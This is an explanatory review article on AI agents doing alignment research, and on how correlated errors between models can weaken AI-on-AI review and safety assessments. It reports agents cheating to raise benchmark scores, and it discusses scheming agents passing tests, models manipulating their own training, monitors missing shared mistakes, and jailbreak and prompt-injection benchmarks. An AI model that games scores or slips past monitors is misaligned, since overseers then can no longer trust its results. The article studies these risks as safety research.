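The agents had some advantages in this comparison. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had several times as many working hours. The agents could also score as many attempts as they liked on the same test questions, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting those questions. On new tasks, which were a better test, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

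Wen and colleagues also tried a method that had scored 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This method treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence that could be wrong. In a simplified version, suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and prefers answer A, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance. Combining the two gives

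odds of A = (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.58,

or a 37% chance, so the training now leans towards B. If the strong model has no opinion and gives A a 50% chance, the result is the teacher's original 70%, and nothing changes. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way. They tried only this one method, so the others might still work. (Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but others had higher scores.)

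### What different starting points changed

Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague one-line direction. One direction suggested interpretability tools, for example, and another suggested giving some training examples more weight. The agents could read each other's findings on a shared forum, but *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that they exchanged no direct messages.

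Wen and colleagues compared this team with nine agents that had no assigned directions. The undirected agents made slower progress and finished with a score just under 0.69, almost three times the human result of 0.23 but well below the directed team's 0.97.

The undirected agents crowded into self-training and a few other approaches, so the entropy of their ideas across Claude's eleven families fell quickly, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

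Assigning directions can help because undirected agents may all overlook a less popular family. Suppose each of nine undirected agents chooses self-training 70% of the time and each of the other ten families 3% of the time. The chance that at least one agent tries a given one of those ten is 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%. Assigning an agent to that family raises the chance to 100%.

The directed agents found several quite different methods that beat the researchers' 0.23:

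| How the method handles the teacher's labels | Score |
|---|---|
| Trusts labels that agree with a true-or-false signal inside the strong model | 0.93 |
| Treats labels as evidence and revises them, as in the example above | 0.78 |
| Keeps labels that fit the way the strong model groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Softens labels that the strong model finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

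Having several methods is useful because they can fail in different circumstances. The method that made results on code worse relied heavily on the strong model's initial guesses, which were poor for code. Training on the teacher's most confident labels first doesn't depend on those guesses, so it might work better on code.

The experiment had only one team of nine agents in each condition. Because the agents read one another's posts, one lucky result could have changed what the whole team did, so the difference between the teams may partly be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the directions helped because they differed or because they contained good suggestions. A third team, with one good direction for all nine agents, would have helped separate these explanations.

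Agents seem to do better with vague directions. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments. The pool also leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Agents that worked from the pool did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. An agent with a vague direction can change the details after a bad result.

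Wen and colleagues also considered an evolutionary search, which can protect variety by giving neglected directions more chances, but they prefer to let agents read the training logs. A search that uses only scores may drop a good idea that scored badly because of one wrong setting, much as Zollman's researchers abandon the better method after a few unlucky results. An agent that reads the logs can find the wrong setting and try again.

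### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In August, Chen and colleagues set agents to work on their ten alignment failures, among them jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each failure, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the guide and each other's results. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed.
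3. After a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small target model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a forum and started again. This continued for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an overall score of ∛(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 34%. If it made no improvement on the third, its overall score would be zero.

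The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking. The methods also reduced the failures on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They may have made models worse at following instructions, since scores for this fell in all ten cases, though each drop was within the margin of error. In both studies, some agents tried to cheat to raise their scores, and the researchers excluded the cases they caught.

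The August methods also did better on an advanced model than the method Wen and colleagues had tried in April. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, they had closed 65% of the early version's safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

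For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% over several runs.

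These results don't show that agents have better ideas than people. The agents could learn from each attempt, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw it run. Because scores were geometric means across benchmarks, an idea scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark, a problem a researcher might have fixed with a second try. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero.

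The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods for each failure. If every method, human or AI, truly closed 40% of the gap and measurement noise had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 would score about 53% on average and the best of four about 45%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias. They interpret the results as supporting a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

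### Each problem had its favorite method

On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods took the same approach, and agreement was also high on most of the other failures. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), an earlier version of the paper, gives the shares for all ten failures. One type of training accounted for at least 88% of the methods on seven of them and for 51% to 61% on the other three.

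This convergence is harder to see when all ten failures are counted together, mainly because different problems have different standard methods. Of the 1,601 methods, 56% used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, 28% used preference optimization, and 14% used self-distillation, in which a model learns to match its own outputs. Most of the rest merged models. This mix has an entropy of 1.49 bits, as much variety as 2.8 equally common types. For sycophancy alone, the equivalent number of types is about 1.1.

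Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. Human researchers read that literature too, and the best human idea and the best agent method for deception were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as to a neutral question. The agents also switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization for jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty once it performed better.

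### Starting from human ideas

If agents converge because they all start from the same literature, human ideas might lead them in different directions. One test compared 30 teams that each started with a human idea to 30 that chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no clear difference. The teams given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better.

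Chen and colleagues then tested several human ideas at once on jailbreaks. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea that all five agents shared, and seven had a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for those with one. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 equally used families out of eight. No kind of team did significantly better than the others.

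This doesn't mean that human ideas are useless to agents. Chen and colleagues point out that every team had read the same survey of published work, most of which presumably came from people. Teams without a human starting point therefore still had many human ideas to use. The human proposals weren't free of AI either. The researchers had to come up with the concept themselves, but they could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their ideas.

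### Accepting only surprising ideas

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the agents more original. In new runs on sycophancy and power seeking, an agent could train a model only if an AI judge rated its method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The judge searched the literature and considered whether a researcher would predictably think of the method. If the judge rejected a method, the agent could submit another, with no limit on attempts.

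| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, human idea | 36 | 41 |
| Surprise, best agent method without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Surprise, best agent method with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Gap closed without the filter | 23% | 41% |
| Gap closed with the filter | 34% | 41% |
| Safety in audits, compared with no filter | Worse | Much better |

The audits used Petri, a tool in which one model holds test conversations with another to provoke bad behavior. Their results did not match the benchmark scores on sycophancy, where the surprising method closed more of the gap but was barely safer than the untrained model in the test conversations. The 11-point gain may also be luck, because there was only one filtered run per failure. When Chen and colleagues repeated runs in other sycophancy tests, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure, which were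 up to 12 points.

The filter results show that agents can, when required, produce methods that an AI judge rates as unusual. Without that requirement, they were somewhat less original than people. Across the seven failures with human ideas, Chen and colleagues report an average surprise score of 42 for the human ideas, 33 for typical agent ideas and 36 for the agents' winning methods. All the judges were Claude models, so they and the agents might treat the same ideas as obvious.

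Filtering for surprising ideas also doesn't necessarily make the ideas more varied. The filter compares each method with published work, so five agents could all pass it with the same unusual idea. To increase variety, a filter would also have to compare the agents' ideas with one another, as DivAlign does with its suggestions for researchers.

### Why did variety help in only one study?

In the weak-to-strong experiment, the more varied team did better. Across the ten failures, the breadth of the search was unrelated to performance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second comes mostly from observing runs without changing how varied they were. On average, variety stayed at about half its maximum throughout, so a rising score is little evidence of what more variety would have done.

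Chen and colleagues add that the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, while most teams were still exploring. They conclude that exploration is the productive part. But the first improvements are usually the easiest, so scores would probably rise fastest early even if variety made no difference.

The jailbreak test did change the amount of variety, and with seven teams of each kind it is more reliable than a comparison of two teams. But the extra variety was small and lasted for only about the first 20 of 150 methods. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the directed agents' ideas stayed different from one another for much longer. Chen and colleagues therefore showed that a brief increase in variety at the start didn't help, which leaves open whether a lasting increase would.

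The shared literature review may also explain part of the difference. It gave every agent a choice of known methods at the start, so the agents needed less help from assigned directions. It may also have drawn them towards the most prominent method. On sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29% of the gap with a review and 21% without one, though each figure comes from a single run. Wen and colleagues gave their agents some existing methods to build on but don't describe a similar review.

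The number of attempts also matters. A team that makes 150 attempts and sees its score after each one can keep refining one good method, so its best result may depend more on persistence than on how many kinds of method it tried. This would also help explain why human starting points made so little difference.

The difference between the problems probably matters most. Published methods for weak-to-strong supervision mostly scored around 0.2, so an agent that stuck to the obvious approach could miss a large improvement. For the ten failures, more of the existing methods already worked. The choice of method also mattered a lot in another test, on sycophancy. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap. This rose to 19% when agents could also use one form of self-distillation, and to 26% when they had no restrictions. Nearly all the unrestricted agents chose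 self-distillation, so converging did little harm. If they had all settled on supervised fine-tuning, they would have lost most of the gain.

This fits the models of scientific communities, in which variety helps most when nobody knows which method is best. It also suggests that agents working on a new problem should take different directions and keep to them for some time. Doing so may bring little benefit on a familiar problem with a strong standard method.

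### Diversity, taste or volume?

A common objection to automated research is that models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Wen and colleagues reply that if people judge taste only by results, diversity may matter more than taste. A crude method can outperform an elegant one, and several of the agents' successes came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail and that a person with conventional taste might never have tried.

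Anthropic makes a slightly different argument, that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. A large volume of ideas isn't necessarily diverse, since an agent can try 150 versions of one idea. The study of ten failures supports the argument for volume more than the argument for diversity, because the agents did well while mostly refining one type of method.

Trying many methods works only if each attempt takes little computing time. At half an hour each, 150 methods take 75 hours on one processor. At two days each, they would take 7,200 hours, and it would matter much more which ones were tried first. Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, which would amount to automating research taste. If every laboratory used the same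 predictor, it could also reduce the range of ideas they try.

Agents could also preserve the variety of ideas by keeping records. Researchers usually publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that failed, so others may repeat those failures. Wen and colleagues point out that agents automatically record every failed attempt. Someone who knows why an idea failed can avoid it or fix the fault. But if everyone can see the records, one poorly run experiment could discourage them all from trying a good idea again.

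So far, people can follow what the agents have done. Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect the methods to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can understand.

### The pull towards problems with a score

Wen and colleagues hope that agents will free people to work on vaguer, riskier problems. Agents could also answer practical questions, such as how well a research direction would work with a given amount of computing, before a person commits months to it.

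But agents could also draw researchers strongly toward problems that can be scored automatically. Suppose a researcher can finish two projects a year on any topic without agents. With agents, the researcher can finish eight on problems with an automatic score or three on problems without one. Agents help with both, but anyone who needs results for a job or a grant would now have a much stronger reason to choose problems with a score. To reverse this, employers and funders would have to value a project without a score more than two and a half times as much as a project with one.

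People complained about such a pull before agents could do research. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 essay, compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. It argues that researchers mostly choose easy problems over plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. If that is right, agents would strengthen an existing habit, which is also visible in Silva's data on automated metrics.

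The opposite could happen if agents run out of problems that have a score. Once a standard method closes nearly all of the gap on a benchmark, another paper on that benchmark adds little, and people may move on. The balance depends on how quickly people can turn vague problems into measurable ones. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would automatically build a test for a newly discovered failure from a few examples, and a model that would predict which failures the next generation of AI systems will have. These would give agents more problems to work on, but only where researchers can describe what success looks like.

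*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that hard-to-supervise tasks are common throughout alignment research. One example is deciding what a good benchmark result implies about alignment. A laboratory could use agents to raise its scores on a hundred benchmarks and still need someone to make that judgement.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith proposes a more hopeful answer, which is to first automate the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then use a great deal of it to help automate the rest safely. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for a similar reason. If agents found a method that worked across many areas, it could help train other agents to judge vaguer research. Concentrating on measurable problems for a while would then make sense. But the plan needs methods that transfer, and the method that Wen and colleagues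 tried in production did not transfer.

Even on measurable problems, agents need a variety of tests. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents use a single benchmark to reduce prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three larger teams, each working on one jailbreak benchmark, also made almost no progress on average on the others. For the main experiments, people chose several benchmarks per failure and checked about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each by hand, so even these highly automated projects relied on human judgement about what to measure.

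## Does reliance on the same models make mistakes in alignment research harder to catch?

When agents do research, copies of the same model often check it. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents that proposed methods and the monitors that approved their code all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Separate benchmarks scored the results, so a method with a serious flaw that both missed would usually have scored badly. Much alignment research has no such benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argue that in such research, agents' shared mistakes could convince a laboratory that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent intends harm.

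### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. Alignment research includes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.
2. Agents that learn from human judgement will make mistakes on these tasks, especially mistakes that people tend to miss.
3. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so they will often make the same mistakes.
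4. A laboratory will combine many of the agents' results into an overall safety assessment. If it treats the results as independent, it will be overconfident.

A task can be easy to supervise even without clear criteria. People can reliably tell whether a photo contains a bus, for example, though nobody can write exact rules for doing so. It is much harder to judge whether a test of honesty predicts what a far more capable model will do once deployed, because researchers can't safely release the model to find out. Experts can also share a mistaken belief for a long time, as when most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

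The second step follows from how developers train agents. If they reward research that satisfies human reviewers, training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, so this step is partly a prediction about later agents.

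To illustrate the last step, they imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose each paper reports a test that a harmless agent always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. Before reading the papers, a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance the agent is scheming. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce that chance to 0.1%.

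Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case any agent would pass all ten tests. The chance of scheming is then 9%, more than ninety times higher, even if every experiment was carried out perfectly. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would still leave the chance at 9%.

### How much are ten similar papers worth?

Statisticians have a formula for evidence whose errors are correlated. If n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of the estimates is as precise as the average of

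n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This comes from comparing variances. If each estimate has variance σ², the average of the n correlated estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent ones has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

| Correlation r | Ten papers are worth | A hundred papers are worth | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
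| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ninety extra papers add less than a fifth of one independent paper. Agents' main advantage is the volume of research they can produce, so correlation limits how much they help.

The formula assumes that all the papers estimate the same quantity equally well and that every pair is equally correlated. Real papers use different methods to study different questions, and some pairs have more in common than others. Groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. These dependencies can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training, which would undermine every paper that had assumed it couldn't.

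Nobody knows the value of r for alignment research, because calculating it requires knowing how wrong each paper is. Researchers can measure shared errors on exam questions because the correct answers are known, but nobody yet knows whether a future agent will scheme.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, since some wrong answers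 are tempting to people as well as models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for shared developers and similar sizes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They subtracted the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy, and compared each model only with those from other developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

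When models share errors, a laboratory gains less from asking several of them to vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's score of 90.5%.

Other studies used the formula above to estimate how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to judge how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers, and their panels included GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

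| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous cases. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. But even on the clearest sentences, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

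The cause of the correlation is unclear. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a common form of reinforcement learning to see whether it would make their errors more alike, but the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Shared training text is another plausible cause, though these studies don't isolate its effect.

All these tests asked models to choose from a few fixed answers. A research project involves many more choices, so two agents' papers may differ more than their test answers do, much as repeated runs of the coding agents in the immigration study differed. But deciding whether the evidence shows that a model is safe is more like giving a single verdict, so the tests may be a better guide to that step.

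### What happens when AI reviews AI?

Shared errors are especially damaging when one model checks another's work. Suppose two models each misjudge 8% of cases, about the same as the three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If their errors are independent, the second model will miss 8% of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%

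of cases. The second model therefore misses 60% of the first one's errors, although it is just as accurate as before.

A model that grades answers without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, as a result, models overrated weaker models. They also underrated stronger ones, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong if it would have given a different one. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

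AI can review papers well, although this is more open-ended than marking an answer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that people and three AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On average, the scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and most of those were correct.

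But Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared different reviewers' criticisms of the same paper and found that 21% of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% from two people. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a person's criticisms, about the same as another person did (26%), and all three AI reviewers together raised only 46%. Adding an AI to a human panel therefore looks useful, but replacing the whole panel would lose many of the points that people raise.

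AI reviewers can also miss serious problems. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a test in which automated reviewers accepted 10 of 37 papers written by agents. More than half of the accepted papers contained fabricated or unsupported claims. In another test, changes that damaged a paper's soundness affected automated reviews no more than superficial edits did. Neither result proves that shared errors were responsible, because a reviewer can miss problems through carelessness alone.

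### Why a missed mistake can cost more here

In most sciences, people who try to build on a result can find mistakes that reviewers missed, but this takes time. Suppose later research corrects such mistakes at a steady rate, halving the number that remain every two years. If a laboratory deployed a model six months after its safety assessment, 84% of the mistakes would still be uncorrected.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, compares alignment research with research that makes AI more capable. Developers can try again if a mistake in capabilities research ruins a training run, but they may not get another chance if a mistake in a safety assessment leads them to deploy a model that causes a catastrophe. The mistake could also spread in a programme like the one Bowkis and colleagues imagine, where each generation of agents helps to assess the next.

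How likely a mistake is to survive until deployment depends on how well people can check the work. Carlsmith separates three kinds of research by the checks available:

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improves | Reducing how often a model is sycophantic |
| Normal science | Use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether punishing a model for writing down bad intentions removes them or only hides them |
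| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Deciding what many experiments imply about a future agent |

The same kind of thinking can fall into different rows. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could check its mathematics and predictions. He puts much alignment research in the second row. He considers it easier to check than biology or neuroscience in some ways, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings and run experiments at computer speed. Those experiments can reveal a mistake even if every model makes it.

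Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about this middle row, because experiments that seem routine involve many judgement calls. An agent that looks for dangerous behavior has to choose which behaviors to test, build a realistic situation and interpret what the model does. If every agent makes the same mistakes in those choices, repeating the experiment won't reveal them.

The two sides largely agree about the final step of a safety assessment, which is to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. Carlsmith says this step makes the assessment partly conceptual. His plan, which is to automate checkable research first, includes experiments on this kind of judgement, such as planting mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that existing methods of supervision mostly break a large question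 into smaller ones, and have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

### Don't human researchers share assumptions too?

Human researchers read the same papers and concentrate on a few areas, so they also make correlated mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and list shared human biases and research methods, alongside shared models, as sources of correlation. They claim that agents add to an existing problem.

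The available comparisons suggest that people's errors are less correlated than models' errors, though not independent. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tasks, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. People had an advantage in this test because their majority view defined the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites earlier research that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

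These figures may not apply to alignment researchers, who have more in common than random forecasters do. If their papers already have a correlation of 0.3, ten are worth only 2.7 independent ones. Replacing the researchers with agents whose papers have a correlation of 0.5 would reduce this to 1.8, a smaller loss than the fall from 10 to 1.8 if the researchers were fully independent.

People may also share the models' biases. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87, but across only five topics). If models learned these biases from people's writing, human reviewers are a less independent check than they might seem. People might also pick up biases by using the models, but this is less clear. Spiro detected no such effect on forecasters after ChatGPT appeared, though the test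 would probably have missed a small one.

### Do agents' records make mistakes easier to find?

Agents can record every attempt, including the failures that people often leave out. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that over 85% of published results are positive. Leaving out failures can make a useless method look good. If a test has a 5% false positive rate, someone who tries 20 useless methods has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. A reader who sees only that success can't tell it from a real one, but a complete record would also show the 19 or so failures.

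Records of how a project was done can help reviewers find hidden flaws. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study by Luo and colleagues in which reviewers looked for methodological failures in AI-generated research. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the paper, little better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when they also had records of the work. The agents used by Chen and colleagues left a similar record in their forum posts.

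A record of every attempt works well against selective reporting but does much less about shared assumptions, because it shows only the failures that the agent's tests could detect. If 150 attempts all use a test that the target model can recognise, the record will contain 150 results with the same flaw, and none will be marked as a failure.

### Can different models or methods provide independent evidence?

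A laboratory could use models from several developers, but estimates of the benefit vary. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation of errors was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference of about 0.05. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with a correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies.

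Mixing strong and weak models made more difference. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But weaker judges make more mistakes. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second set, the mixed panel did better (71.3% compared with 68.0%). A laboratory might therefore use weaker models to flag disagreements for people to investigate, without letting the weaker models outvote the stronger ones.

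Evidence from a different method could be worth much more than another opinion from a similar model. Suppose a laboratory has nine papers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, so that together they are worth 1.8 independent papers. A tenth paper of the same kind adds only 0.02 to that figure, while one whose errors are unrelated to the others adds 1, provided the laboratory gives it enough weight.

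Independent theoretical work might catch mistakes that experiments miss. A mathematical proof that a training method prevents some kinds of deception wouldn't depend on whether a model had recognised a particular test. It would still depend on whether its assumptions hold for real models, which people can check less reliably than the proof itself. If those assumptions came from the same agents or the same theory as the experiments, the proof and the experiments could lead to the same wrong conclusion. Theory is therefore most useful when its assumptions differ from those of the experiments.

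A laboratory that wants independent evidence also has to recognise it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that judging whether a body of research is broad enough is a hard-to-supervise task. If an agent selected a few key papers, the laboratory would have fewer correlations to work out, but it would have to trust the agent's view of which papers matter. Measuring variety with Shannon entropy wouldn't solve the problem. Ten papers in ten categories would get the highest possible score even if they all relied on the same mistaken theory, and an agent that shares the mistake is unlikely to point it out.
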